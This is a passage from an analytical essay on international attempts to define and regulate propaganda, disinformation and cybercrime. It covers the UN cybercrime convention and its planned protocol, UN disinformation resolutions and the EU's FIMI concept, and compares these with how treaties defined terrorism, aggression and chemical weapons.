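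The Russian draft was also narrower than the convention in one respect. Its offence of illegal access would not have covered a hacker who broke into a system and only read confidential files.

Russia complained that the committee had left out the most dangerous crimes. In a statement that summer, the Russian Federation (2024) cited the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall, which it said the attackers had prepared using communications technology. It insisted on a broad list of offences or, failing that, a later protocol. The attack is a serious argument for sharing evidence about terrorism, but a weaker one for creating new offences, since mass murder is already a crime everywhere.

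### Evidence of any serious crime

The rules on evidence restored much of the breadth that Russia failed to secure in the list of offences. Article 35 requires parties to cooperate in collecting and sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. The crime need not involve a computer. It could be a murder that the suspect discussed by email, or a speech offence if its maximum sentence is long enough.

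The UN's earlier convention on organised crime defines "serious crime" in the same way. But according to the UN Ad Hoc Committee's notes, that treaty generally applies only if the crime crosses borders and involves an organised group seeking material benefit, which excludes most political offences. The cybercrime convention has no such conditions, and delegations worried about its reach. The chair therefore added a paragraph to Article 6 providing that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression.

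Each party must create domestic police powers that apply to electronic evidence of any criminal offence, with no four-year threshold. The requirement to allow interception of messages is narrower and covers only serious offences that each party chooses.

### A speech offence in two countries

Suppose Belmora punishes "discrediting the state" with up to five years in prison. An anonymous Belmoran blogger who uses an email company in Arvia accuses ministers of secretly selling grain. Both countries have ratified the convention, and they have no other treaty on legal assistance with each other.

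Belmora first asks Arvia to make the company preserve the blogger's data. Arvia would have to preserve the data for at least 60 days. It could not refuse at this stage merely because the blog post is legal in Arvia, unless it had reserved that right.

Belmora then requests the blogger's name and messages. The five-year penalty makes the offence a serious crime, so Arvia must cooperate unless it has a ground for refusing. It could have several:

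- The conduct is not a crime in Arvia. The two offences need not have the same name, so this ground fails if Arvia punishes the same post as, for example, an insult to officials.
- Helping would probably harm Arvia's sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.
- Arvian law would forbid its own authorities to take the same step in a similar case.
- Arvia has substantial grounds for believing that Belmora wants to punish the blogger for political opinions.

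Arvia would have to give reasons for refusing. The Russian draft of 2021 would have barred Arvia from refusing on the ground that the offence was political.

The blogger's safety therefore depends largely on Arvia. If Arvia has a similar speech law and friendly relations with Belmora, it can hand over the messages. The paragraph on human rights gives Arvia a good reason to refuse, but the convention doesn't create a court the blogger could appeal to. If the blogger had fled to Arvia, Belmora could not use the convention to demand extradition, because its extradition rules cover only the listed offences.

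### The votes on human rights

Before the committee approved the text, Iran asked for votes on deleting several provisions. Three of them concerned human rights.

| Proposed deletion | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2), against reading the convention as permitting the suppression of rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 24, safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22), refusing help with persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

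Russia voted for all three deletions. China abstained on the first and supported the third. India supported the first and third but voted to keep the safeguards on police powers, so the discontent extended beyond Russia's closest allies. After losing these votes, the minority let the committee approve the whole convention without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had campaigned against the convention. They feared that governments would use it against dissidents, journalists and independent security researchers. They wanted states to reject the treaty unless its scope was narrowed and its protections strengthened. The negotiators narrowed the scope somewhat by shortening the list of offences, but the rules on evidence leave the groups' main concern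 in place. Article 24 requires safeguards such as independent review only "as appropriate" and under each state's own law.

### Signatures and reservations

Seventy-two states signed the treaty, often called the Hanoi Convention, at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Only two more had signed by May 2026, but the total reached 96 by mid-November. States have until 31 December 2026 to sign, which may explain the later increase. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that the signatories include Australia, Canada, Britain and two-thirds of the European Union's members.

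Only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam have ratified the convention, which needs 37 more ratifications to enter into force. The United States has not signed it. This matters because, as Pavlova and colleagues point out, most of the electronic evidence investigators need is in the United States and a few allied countries.

Russia has signed the convention but not yet ratified it. Meduza reported in August that the government would send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026 and planned to attach reservations, but had not disclosed their content. Russia also plans a separate statement objecting to the convention's title.

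Russian officials nevertheless describe the convention as a success. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, Grigory Lukyantsev of the foreign ministry called it the first universal treaty on information security and argued that it would give states a legal basis for protecting their "information space". Petr Litvishko, who works on international legal cooperation for Russia, described it in 2024 as "a new universal instrument at our disposal" for fighting information crime, including in dealings with "unfriendly" states.

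Seger concludes that the convention is "certainly not the treaty that Russia wanted" and that interest in the Budapest Convention grew during the negotiations. Pavlova and colleagues agree that Russia prevailed on procedure but lost on most of the substance, though they attribute the final agreement more to negotiators' fatigue than to shared views. The list of offences fits Seger's view well but not Lukyantsev's description, since most of the offences are hacking, fraud and sexual abuse. But Seger also expects Russia to try to use the convention against dissidents abroad, and the rules on evidence give it a way to request other countries' help.

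### The planned protocol

As part of the compromise, the General Assembly agreed to negotiate a protocol on "additional criminal offences as appropriate". Talks begin in Vienna in January 2027 and continue in New York in 2028. Propp sees the January meeting as another chance for Russia to advance its efforts to control information.

Russia presented a draft in June 2026 (RAPSI) that brings back much of what was dropped in 2024, including provisions on terrorism, extremism, drugs, arms and suicide. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the draft as broader than China's proposal. It would also preserve states' power to punish any other intentional unlawful act committed through information and communications technologies that causes substantial harm, so its list of offences would not be exhaustive.

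Both countries have added artificial intelligence to their proposals. Russia's draft covers criminal uses of AI, and a Russian prosecutor, Sergei Plokhov, wants the convention to define AI terms (RAPSI). China would make it a crime to use AI to intentionally spread false information. Under such a rule, the false story about Belmora's grain could be an offence if the website's editor generated it with a chatbot, but not if the editor wrote the same words without AI.

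Western governments have responded by proposing tests for any new offence. Britain asks whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the crime. Norway's test would not settle the argument over false news, because China could reply that AI changes its scale. The European Union wants offences to be clearly defined and specific to cybercrime, which would be a harder test for a ban on "false information" to meet.

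Some proposals address issues other than political speech. Brazil, for example, has raised online violence against women and children. States have also not yet agreed on rules of procedure for the convention's future conference of parties. Talks stalled in January 2026 over the role of outside organisations.

The conference cannot consider a protocol for adoption until the convention has at least 60 parties. It must then seek consensus, but if that fails it can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds vote. The protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. The convention has three ratifications so far, so even if negotiators finish a text in 2028, the conference might not be able to vote on it for years.

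## Disinformation at the United Nations since 2017

The UN's human rights bodies took up false information after the 2016 American election made "fake news" a worldwide complaint. They wrote more about "disinformation" and less about "propaganda" than their predecessors had. UN bodies have not agreed on a definition of disinformation either, though the newer word ought to be easier to define, since officials can check a fact more easily than they can judge whether a broadcast is hostile.

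### Rules for governments' own speech

In March 2017, four freedom of expression experts from the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights met in Vienna. David Kaye, the UN's expert, warned that efforts against fake news could lead to censorship, according to Freedex's *Freedom of expression monitors issue joint declaration* (2017).

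The *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017) says states should abolish general bans on vague categories such as "false news" or "non-objective information". It also says state actors should not make or sponsor statements that they "know or reasonably should know to be false" (disinformation) or that show "a reckless disregard for verifiable information" (propaganda).

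These definitions are unusual because disinformation includes careless error, much as in the 1936 broadcasting convention, and propaganda no longer includes accurate but one-sided material. The experts could set a strict test because it applied only to governments. Arvia's state radio would break the standard by exaggerating Belmora's grain sale without checking the figure, but a private newspaper that made the same mistake would not.

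Under the declaration, a state may jam a foreign station or withdraw its rebroadcasting rights only after a court or other independent body has found serious and persistent breaches of a legitimate rule, and only if other remedies have failed. The EU's 2022 ban on RT would not have met this test, because the member governments imposed it themselves. However, the declaration is non-binding advice from four experts.

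In *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye's successor, Khan (2021), defined disinformation more narrowly, as "false information that is disseminated intentionally to cause serious social harm". Khan compared definitions from several other bodies. The European Commission's definition covers verifiably false or misleading information that may cause public harm, if the aim is to deceive or to make money. The definition used by a UN-backed commission on broadband leaves out intention.

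Suppose a Belmoran teenager invents a story about bread running out, purely to earn advertising money. The story is disinformation under the Commission's definition and probably under the broadband commission's. It is probably not disinformation under Khan's, because the teenager does not care whether anyone panics.

Khan left out campaigns that governments direct at other countries' populations, explaining that the subject needed more consultation. Treaty drafters had been arguing about these campaigns since the 1930s. Only three governments sent submissions for the report, compared with 119 civil society organisations and academic bodies.

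### Two resolutions

Governments adopted their own texts soon afterwards. Pakistan initiated the UN General Assembly's *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2021), resolution 76/227. About three months later, the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, adopted resolution 49/21 at Ukraine's request. The table uses the final draft of the Council's resolution, *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2022), which the Council adopted with some oral changes.

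| | General Assembly, December 2021 | Human Rights Council, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Pakistan and "like-minded countries" | Ukraine and 47 others, mostly European, including the United States |
| Description of disinformation | "Intentionally false or misleading information" | "False or manipulated information intended to deceive and mislead audiences", to cause harm or for gain |
| What states should do | Counter disinformation that undermines "peace and cooperation" | Refrain from running or sponsoring disinformation campaigns at home or abroad |
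| Protection against censorship | Responses must comply with human rights law | The same, with a warning against "vague and overly broad laws" and a condemnation of internet shutdowns |
| The word "propaganda" | Used once, alongside disinformation | Not used |

The sponsors had different worries. In *Keynote Address by the Foreign Minister of Pakistan*, Bhutto Zardari said that "hybrid warfare" through disinformation is often "the opening salvo of intervention and conflict". This resembles the older complaint about hostile propaganda, and it leads naturally to a duty to counter disinformation from abroad. Ukraine and its partners put more weight on restraining governments, both as sources of disinformation and as censors.

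Both resolutions passed without a vote. According to UN News' *UN's rights council adopts 'fake news' resolution* (2022), China called disinformation a common enemy but dissociated itself from the Council's text, saying it paid too little attention to root causes. Venezuela accused some sponsors of running disinformation campaigns themselves. Still, no member called for a vote, not even Russia, which had invaded Ukraine five weeks earlier. As in 1947, governments found it easy to condemn something each blamed on others, in a text that could not bind them.

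Both texts cite the 1966 covenant's paragraph on incitement to hatred but omit the preceding one, on propaganda for war. This is strange for a Ukrainian initiative in the spring of 2022. One likely reason is that many of Ukraine's co-sponsors, including the United States, Britain and the Nordic countries, had made reservations to the omitted paragraph.

In 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights*, a report the General Assembly had requested. He acknowledged that there was no clear definition or "shared common understanding" of disinformation. From the studies and submissions, he drew three common elements: the information is inaccurate, the speaker intends to deceive, and the speaker's purpose is to do serious harm. But he also noted that two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, had used the word for harmful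 falsehoods regardless of motive. He warned that no definition should cover satire or parody.

### False news laws and the cost of doing nothing

National governments have acted against false information without an agreed definition of disinformation. They jailed at least 34 journalists on "fake news" charges in 2020, compared with one in 2012, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures that Khan cites. At least 17 states passed laws against false information about the pandemic in roughly a year. The UN Secretary-General reported that by 2022 civil society groups had counted at least 83 states with recent laws on false news, disinformation or defamation.

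Many of these laws barely define what they prohibit. Singapore's definition is circular because it counts a statement as false if any part of it is "false or misleading". Under that definition, a Belmoran reporter who correctly revealed the secret grain sale but gave the wrong month would have made a false statement. Other laws punish information that provokes "public opinion" or damages the reputation of public institutions, which accurate reporting often does.

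Khan cites Egypt's prosecution of journalists and human rights defenders for "false news" after they published reports on human rights in the country. She also cites Bangladesh, where the detention of cartoonists, bloggers and journalists under a digital security law led to allegations of torture and death in custody. Judges in Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, however, struck down false news offences, some of which dated from colonial times, and a West African regional court ordered the Gambia to repeal its own.

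One counterargument is that false information also hurts people, and that governments have a duty to protect them. UN Secretary-General Guterres argued in *Information integrity on digital platforms* (2023) that the lack of agreed definitions "should not result in inertia". He pointed to people who refused vaccines or basic precautions after seeing false claims about COVID-19 and then fell ill. UN News described a smaller case, in which Colombians went to a UN office for food because a fraudulent message had promised it.

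Disinformation does real harm, although Khan noted research suggesting that only a small proportion of people encounter it. But the worst cases do not always justify the laws that governments pass against it. In Myanmar the military ran a "true news information team", which posted doctored and mislabelled photographs during the Rohingya crisis. Facebook blocked the team's accounts in 2018. A false news law would not have helped the Rohingya, because the military, which posted the photographs, was part of the government that would have enforced it. The 2017 standard for state actors fits this case much better.

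Narrower laws can deal with some of the remaining harm. Khan accepted that electoral law could forbid falsehoods about the integrity of a vote, if the ban were precise and temporary. That would allow a rule against announcing a false polling date, but probably not one against misleading claims about a candidate. Guterres added that existing laws on defamation and harassment had sometimes worked against disinformation.

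### Information integrity

After 2022 the UN increasingly described the kind of information it wanted to protect rather than the disinformation it wanted to stop. The 2023 brief defined "information integrity" as "the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". Engineers use "integrity" for data that nobody has altered, and a computer can confirm that a newspaper article is unchanged. Accuracy is a much harder standard, because someone has to decide whether the article is true.

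A year later the United Nations (2024) dropped that definition. Its Global Principles for Information Integrity describe information integrity as involving "a pluralistic information space" that supports human rights, peace and sustainability. The five principles are societal trust and resilience, healthy incentives, public empowerment, independent media, and transparency and research. Bot Populi's *UN Global Principles on Information Integrity* called the term highly contested and contrasted the new description with the narrow 2023 definition.

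The change has some merit, because a government can fund independent media or give researchers access to platforms' data without ruling on any particular article, much as UNESCO's aid for news agencies avoided the argument over "balanced" news. The Principles also recommend that technology companies review business models that reward sensational falsehoods. But the 2024 description is more a list of good things than a definition, and nobody could use it to decide whether a given message violates information integrity.

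The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, includes a section on information integrity. ITU's *Information Integrity* reproduces the compact's commitments to provide "independent, fact-based" information and to help people find reliable information in a crisis. Governments also call on platforms to be more transparent about how they moderate and recommend content.

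Some states resisted even this mild approach. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted*, more than ten states objected to drafts of the compact. On the day of adoption, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria tried to add to the pact a paragraph against UN intervention in matters "essentially within" states' domestic jurisdiction, but the Assembly adopted the pact without it.

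### The EU's test of conduct

The European Union's diplomatic service uses a different term, "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. It describes FIMI as a manipulative, intentional and coordinated pattern of behaviour that is mostly legal but could harm a society's values, procedures and political processes. The information does not have to be false. Those responsible may be states or private groups, including proxies inside the target country.

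The idea comes partly from the researcher Camille François, who in 2019 divided online deception into manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. The UN Secretary-General cited experts who recommended acting on the first two and leaving content alone. Social media companies were already doing this. In 2021, for example, Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 52 networks in 34 countries for running coordinated campaigns through fake accounts.

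A technique that the UN Secretary-General described in 2023 shows how this test differs from information integrity. Suppose Arvian agents build a copy of a respected Belmoran newspaper's website and use it to publish a factually correct story that the government has secretly sold half the grain reserve. Three hundred fake accounts then share the story.

This is a clear case of FIMI, because a foreign government has hidden behind a fake newspaper and fake readers. Belmora can ask the platform to remove the accounts without disputing the grain figure. A real Belmoran newspaper that confirms the story and prints it has done nothing wrong.

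The concept of information integrity is less useful here. Under the 2023 definition, the story is accurate but comes from an unreliable source. Under the 2024 description, Arvia has helped pluralistic debate by telling Belmorans something important that their government was hiding, but has harmed it by deceiving them about who is speaking. Smulders regards a related trick, forging another state's documents or impersonating its agencies, as a mark of subversive disinformation, and fears that its lasting effect is to make people distrust anything a government tells them.

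Now suppose Arvia's state radio broadcasts under its own name that Belmora has sold the entire reserve, and its director knows this is false. The 2023 definition easily covers the lie. FIMI fits less well, because Arvia has not disguised anything. Officials could call the lie itself manipulative, but then they would have to judge truth again, which the test was supposed to avoid. (Whether either campaign is unlawful intervention is a separate question, which depends on coercion.)

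The EU has also gone beyond hidden conduct. In 2022 it suspended RT and Sputnik, which Russia openly owned. The reference to "values" in the EU's description is nearly as broad as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's concern for a country's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". The main safeguard is that the conduct must be manipulative, so a government that reads "manipulative" loosely could apply the EU's term to foreign journalism it dislikes.

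Another difficulty is that platforms can see when hundreds of accounts share a device or a payment method, but outsiders usually cannot. A conduct test therefore depends heavily on these companies, which may have their own reasons to look harder in some countries than in others.

### New alignments in 2025 and 2026

American policy changed abruptly in January 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order against federal "censorship" on the first day of his second term. In it he accused the previous administration of suppressing speech in the name of fighting disinformation. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation and interference, which had the EU's term in its name.

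That November the United States voted in the General Assembly's Third Committee against a resolution that dealt with disinformation, hate speech and AI. Only Argentina and Paraguay also voted against it, while 169 states voted in favour and four abstained, according to *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship* by C-Fam, a conservative American campaign group. C-Fam exaggerates when it describes the text as a plan for worldwide censorship, because such resolutions cannot oblige governments or companies to remove anything. The group quotes an American diplomat who objected to "frameworks that undermine state sovereignty and undermine free speech" and to a centralised model for regulating AI.

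American delegates made the same objection about free speech in 1947. The appeal to sovereignty is more surprising, because Moscow and Beijing had usually made it against Washington. It resembles the argument behind Russia's failed 2024 amendment.

Russia and China readily use the word "disinformation". Within days of invading Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, with a penalty of up to 15 years in prison. The state news agency TASS later helped found an international fact-checking network. China wants the planned cybercrime protocol to cover false information that people spread with AI. A government can therefore use the language of fact-checking and disinformation to protect official accounts from challenge.

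The newest UN text is a Human Rights Council resolution of 6 July 2026, which follows those of 2022 and 2024. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026), the Council adopted it by consensus. It repeats the call for states not to run disinformation campaigns and the warning against vague criminal laws. It also calls for tools such as watermarks and labels that help people identify AI-generated content. Like the conduct test, these tools show where material came from but don't assess whether it is true.

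The Council also requested a study of AI and disinformation, including "in the context of foreign information manipulation and interference". This EU term has thus entered a UN text, though only as a subject for study. The results are due at the Council's 67th session, probably in early 2028. The Council acted by consensus, but neither the United States nor Russia was a member at the time.

Western governments used to defend the free flow of information, while the Soviet bloc and many developing countries sought to control it. This division no longer predicts how states vote on non-binding texts about disinformation. Pakistan and Ukraine have each led successful resolutions, and the United States has opposed one that its European allies supported. That one lopsided vote is limited evidence, especially as the resolution also covered AI regulation, and a later American government could return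 to the European position.

The division has persisted more strongly where a text would oblige states to punish speech. In the talks on the cybercrime protocol, Russia and China want new offences that cover content, and European governments want narrow ones. The EU is interested in manipulation but remains unwilling to accept a general crime of spreading false information.

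## Why the definitions failed: a comparison with terrorism, aggression and chemical weapons

Since 1936, states have made at least ten attempts to regulate propaganda, false news or harmful information through an international text. None produced a general definition that most states accept.

| Attempt | Disputed term | Sponsor | Main objector | What states adopted | Use since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
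| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | "Good international understanding" | League of Nations | Nobody openly; Germany, Japan and the United States stayed away | A treaty whose articles avoid the word "propaganda" | No known dispute |
| Warmongering, 1947 | "Propaganda for a new war" | Soviet Union | United States and Britain | A condemnation without penalties | Governments quote it against each other |
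| False news, 1948–1952 | "False or distorted" reports | France | United States, over compulsory publication | A right to circulate a correction | No known use |
| Civil and political rights covenant, 1966 | "Propaganda for war" | Soviet bloc and many newly independent states | Most Western democracies | An undefined ban, with many reservations | National laws that differ widely |
| Satellite television, 1972–1982 | Six kinds of illegal broadcast | Soviet Union | United States | A non-binding call to notify and consult | Governments mostly turned to controls at home |
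| UNESCO media declaration, 1976–1978 | State responsibility for the media | Soviet bloc | Western governments | A declaration without specific duties | Little practical effect |
| Declaration on intervention, 1981 | "Hostile propaganda" | A General Assembly majority | Western states | A non-binding text that keeps the phrase | Russia and China cite it to defend controls at home |
| Information security, since 1998 | "Information weapon" | Russia, often with China | United States and its allies | Eleven voluntary norms on particular acts | A directory of contacts, and many accusations |
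| Cybercrime, 2017–2024 | Use of technology "for criminal purposes" | Russia | United States and EU members | A treaty with eleven listed offences | Not yet in force |
| Disinformation, 2021–2022 | "Disinformation" | Pakistan and, separately, Ukraine | Nobody called a vote | Two non-binding resolutions | Later resolutions repeat parts of them |

### Five explanations

Vague wording does not fully explain why the definitions failed, because it has often helped states to agree. Twenty-eight governments signed the 1936 convention despite its loose terms, and supporters of the 1982 satellite resolution read its main phrase in opposite ways. Precision has not guaranteed success. The convention on the right of correction sets exact steps and deadlines, but only 17 states have joined it. Six governments accepted Russia's elaborate definitions of information war in 2009, but Russia later left them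 out of the texts it hoped the whole UN would accept.

Another possible explanation is that a ban on falsehood needs a judge, and rival governments do not trust the same one. The 1936 convention supports this. Three signatories announced what they might do before any court had ruled, and the Soviet Union later refused to let disputes go to court without its consent. The explanation is weaker where truth was not the issue. Western governments opposed a ban on calls for war, even though such calls can be accurate in every detail. They also opposed the Soviet consent rule for satellite broadcasts, which would have let a government refuse a channel without judging its programmes. The explanation works better if it also covers judgments about motive and lawfulness, since somebody has to decide whether a war is self-defence or a broadcast is interference.

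The constitutional explanation fits the United States, which cited its free speech protections in 1947, in the satellite talks and in its reservation to the covenant. It fits America's allies less well. Most of Western Europe took government regulation of broadcasting for granted, Germany accepted the ban on propaganda for war without a reservation, and the EU suspended RT in 2022. Free speech guarantees also don't stop a government from promising not to lie to foreigners, yet in recent years governments have made that promise only in non-binding resolutions.

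This suggests that governments want to keep using propaganda themselves. A British minister defended "the right of propaganda" in Parliament in 1937, and Larson found offenders on every side in the 1960s. But by early 1940 Britain, France and 19 other states had joined the 1936 convention, which restricted their own stations. The explanation is also hard to test, because governments rarely admit this motive and a sceptic can dismiss any agreement they reach as too weak to constrain them.

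Finally, the states that mattered most have often stayed outside these agreements. This was true of the 1936 convention and may be true of the cybercrime convention. The United States was absent from this year's talks on the cybercrime convention's rules of procedure and "continues to review and consider" its position, according to Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime. But the United States and Russia are both parties to the 1966 covenant, and states still disagree about what its ban on war propaganda means. The United States, Russia and China also helped write the 2015 cyber norms. Absence is probably more a result of the underlying problem than its cause, because these states had some reason to stay away.

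The explanation about judges holds up best, provided it covers more than judgments of truth. But failures alone are not enough to identify a cause. States negotiated nearly all of these texts through large international organisations, for example, and that is probably not why they failed. A better test is whether treaties have dealt successfully with other contested words.

### Words that people will always dispute

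People may never agree on what some words mean. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), by the philosopher Gallie, begins with an ordinary disagreement in which one person says that a picture is painted in oils and another says it is tempera. They agree on how to use the words, so an expert could settle the matter. Gallie thought that with some other concepts, people inevitably go on arguing about the proper use. Such concepts express approval or disapproval, and they have several parts that people can reasonably rank in different orders.

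"Propaganda" in its pejorative sense fits this description well, and so do "terrorism" and "aggression". Calling something a chemical weapon is also an accusation, but the dispute is more often about facts, as it was with the painting. Chemical weapons are therefore the least similar to propaganda of the three comparisons.

If contested meaning were enough to prevent a treaty definition, states should have failed with aggression as well as terrorism.

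### Terrorism

States have cooperated against terrorism for decades without a general definition of it. The draft comprehensive convention in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2013) lists sixteen treaties, protocols and amendments from 1963 to 2005, each on a specific subject such as hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing, financing or the marking of plastic explosives. In 2006 all UN members also agreed on a common approach to fighting terrorism, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*.

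The comprehensive convention, which India proposed, would add a general offence. A person commits it by unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage in order to frighten a population, or to force a government or international organisation to act or not to act. The offence depends on the person's purpose, which a court can infer from the act's "nature or context". If Arvian agents bombed a Belmoran market during a border dispute, prosecutors would not need a written confession to prove the purpose.

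This definition has not been the main obstacle. The talks' coordinator, Maria Telalian of Greece, told delegates in 2013 that the outstanding issues were mostly about Article 3, which covers exemptions. Two versions from 2002 differ by only a few words:

| | Coordinator's text | Text from the Organization of the Islamic Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt during armed conflict | Activities of "armed forces" | Activities of "the parties", including under "foreign occupation" |
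| Exempt when a state's military carries out official duties | Activities "governed by" other international law | Activities "in conformity with" international law |

Suppose Arvia occupies a strip of Belmora, and local fighters blow up a fuel depot that supplies the occupying troops. Arvia could argue that the fighters are not "armed forces" under the coordinator's text and are therefore terrorists. The fighters would have a better chance of exemption if the text exempted "the parties" to a conflict instead.

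Now suppose that the two countries are at peace and an Arvian army unit, under orders, blows up a Belmoran power station. International law forbids the attack and therefore governs it, so the coordinator's text would probably exempt the soldiers from this convention. The rival text would not exempt them, because the attack does not conform to international law. Even under the coordinator's text, prosecutors could still charge the soldiers under other laws.

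Governments disagreed over whether the word "terrorism" should apply to resistance movements and soldiers, though few disputed that blowing up a power station could be terrorism. In 2007 Telalian tried to satisfy both sides with a compromise that referred to the rights of "peoples", protected the existing law of war and stressed that exempt acts could still be crimes under other laws. In 2013 Telalian found that delegations favoured finishing the convention but were reluctant to take the necessary steps.

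The coordinator's wording on armed conflict came partly from a 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings. States had accepted much the same exemption in that narrow treaty but would not accept it in a general one. A likely reason is that a treaty on bombings applies only to bombers, whereas a general convention would help decide who counts as a terrorist in every future conflict. Politics may also have changed in the meantime.

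In 2013 the committee recommended a working group to finalise the convention. The General Assembly has since recommended one for its current session (UN Sixth Committee, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*). In July 2026 the Assembly voted 140 to three for a text urging members to "make every effort" to adopt the convention (Prokerala, *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*). In October India was still asking for its adoption (The New Indian Express, *India pushes early adoption of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack*, 2026).

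### Aggression

For a long time, aggression seemed equally impossible to define. In 1951 the expert leading the UN International Law Commission's work on the subject concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression* describes how three special committees then failed to agree on a definition. Some governments feared that any list of aggressive acts would be incomplete and therefore misleading, while others feared that a definition would make the UN less flexible in a crisis. A fourth committee produced a definition in 1974.

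The UN General Assembly adopted the *Definition of Aggression* in 1974 to guide the Security Council. It begins with a general definition, based on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and then lists examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. The Council may decide that an act on the list was too minor to count, or that an unlisted act was aggression.

Negotiators dealt with several objections outside the definition of aggression. Landlocked countries wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their access to the sea, and coastal states worried that arresting foreign fishing boats might count as an attack on a fleet. Each group received a note in a committee report. Negotiators settled one of the hardest disputes, over armed bands that cross a border, by having the definition cover states that send such bands but not those that merely organise or support them.

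The definition was acceptable partly because it left the Council free to ignore it. Wilmshurst found in 2008 that the Council had "scarcely ever" used it. The definition was more useful to the International Court of Justice, which decided in 1986 that its passage on armed bands reflected customary law.

In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, met in Kampala, Uganda, and turned the definition into a crime. Under the ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010), prosecutors must prove three main things:

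1. A state used armed force against another state in a way that meets the 1974 general definition. The text repeats the seven listed examples.
2. The act was a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, judged by its character, gravity and scale. None of these is enough by itself.
3. The accused planned, prepared, started or carried out the act, and was in a position to control or direct the state's political or military action. An ordinary soldier cannot commit this crime.

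*The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (Kreß and von Holtzendorff, 2010) explains that many non-aligned countries wanted the 1974 list without a further threshold, while many NATO members wanted a threshold. The final text includes both the list and a threshold. It also leaves open how far the court may use the rest of the 1974 resolution, which the paper calls "constructively ambiguous". Informal meetings at Princeton University had helped because delegates spent most of their time on technical points and little on the Security Council's role, which the paper calls the political "question of questions".

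Governments also limited whom the court could try. A member can opt out of the court's jurisdiction over its own aggression. The court cannot try a non-member's nationals for this crime, or anyone for committing it on a non-member's territory. These limits do not apply if the Security Council refers a case, but any permanent member can veto a referral. Russia, which is not an ICC member, can therefore block the court from trying its leaders for aggression against Ukraine. *A Historic Chance Missed* (Opinio Juris, 2025) attributes the need for a separate special tribunal to these limits.

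In July 2025 the court's members met to reconsider. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) reports that 49 of the 125 members had by then ratified the 2010 amendments, and that the court had opened no investigations into aggression. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed letting the court act if either the accused's state or the state where the conduct occurred had accepted its power over aggression. The members postponed a decision to 2029. GIPA's *Outcome of the Special Session*, from a group that campaigned for the change, says that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and New Zealand were among those blocking progress.

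Powerful outsiders may still put pressure on a court that has limits like these. Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026) reported that Venezuela and Chad announced their withdrawal two weeks after the American secretary of state promised to "dismantle" the court. By November, Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) reported signs that the remaining members were preparing to change the court's statute to meet American demands.

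The agreement on aggression is strong evidence that a contested word can be defined. It also supports the explanation about judges, because states agreed on the words once they had restricted who could apply them and to whom, without having to settle what aggression means in general. The 2010 conference recorded that its definition was "for the purpose of this Statute only", so a court interpreting the covenant's ban on propaganda for war could not simply treat it as binding.

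### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists of chemicals and a system of inspection. The purpose test is necessary because the same substance can be useful or deadly. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and has also killed soldiers, so a rule based only on its chemistry would either ban it for water treatment or permit it as a weapon. A purpose test can allow water treatment while prohibiting the weapon, and it can also cover poisons invented after the negotiators finished their lists.

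The test would be easy to evade if it were used alone, since a government could always say that its chemicals were for making pesticide. Inspectors use the lists to see which substances deserve attention, and they can compare what they find with what the government says. If an Arvian factory held a hundred times more of a chemical than any pesticide business could need, Belmora would have evidence that did not depend on knowing anyone's intentions.

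Russia's definition of an "information weapon" is also a purpose test, but it has no list of items and no inspectors, so the offended government decides what the technology was for. Inspection would not easily fix this, because a broadcast is already public and the dispute is about what it means. Networks of fake accounts are easier to check, at least for the platforms that host them.

Under the convention, states also accepted restrictions on a weapon that armies had used, which weakens the idea that they never give up a tool they might want. Governments may value propaganda more, since they use it every day, even in peacetime.

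### When vague wording helps

Negotiators often accept vague wording to reach agreement. *Climate Change Agreements* (Bellinger, 2016) introduced a paper by the American climate lawyer Sue Biniaz on punctuation and thirty other ways of resolving differences in a text. The cybercrime negotiators used punctuation in this way when they put a semicolon in their convention's title.

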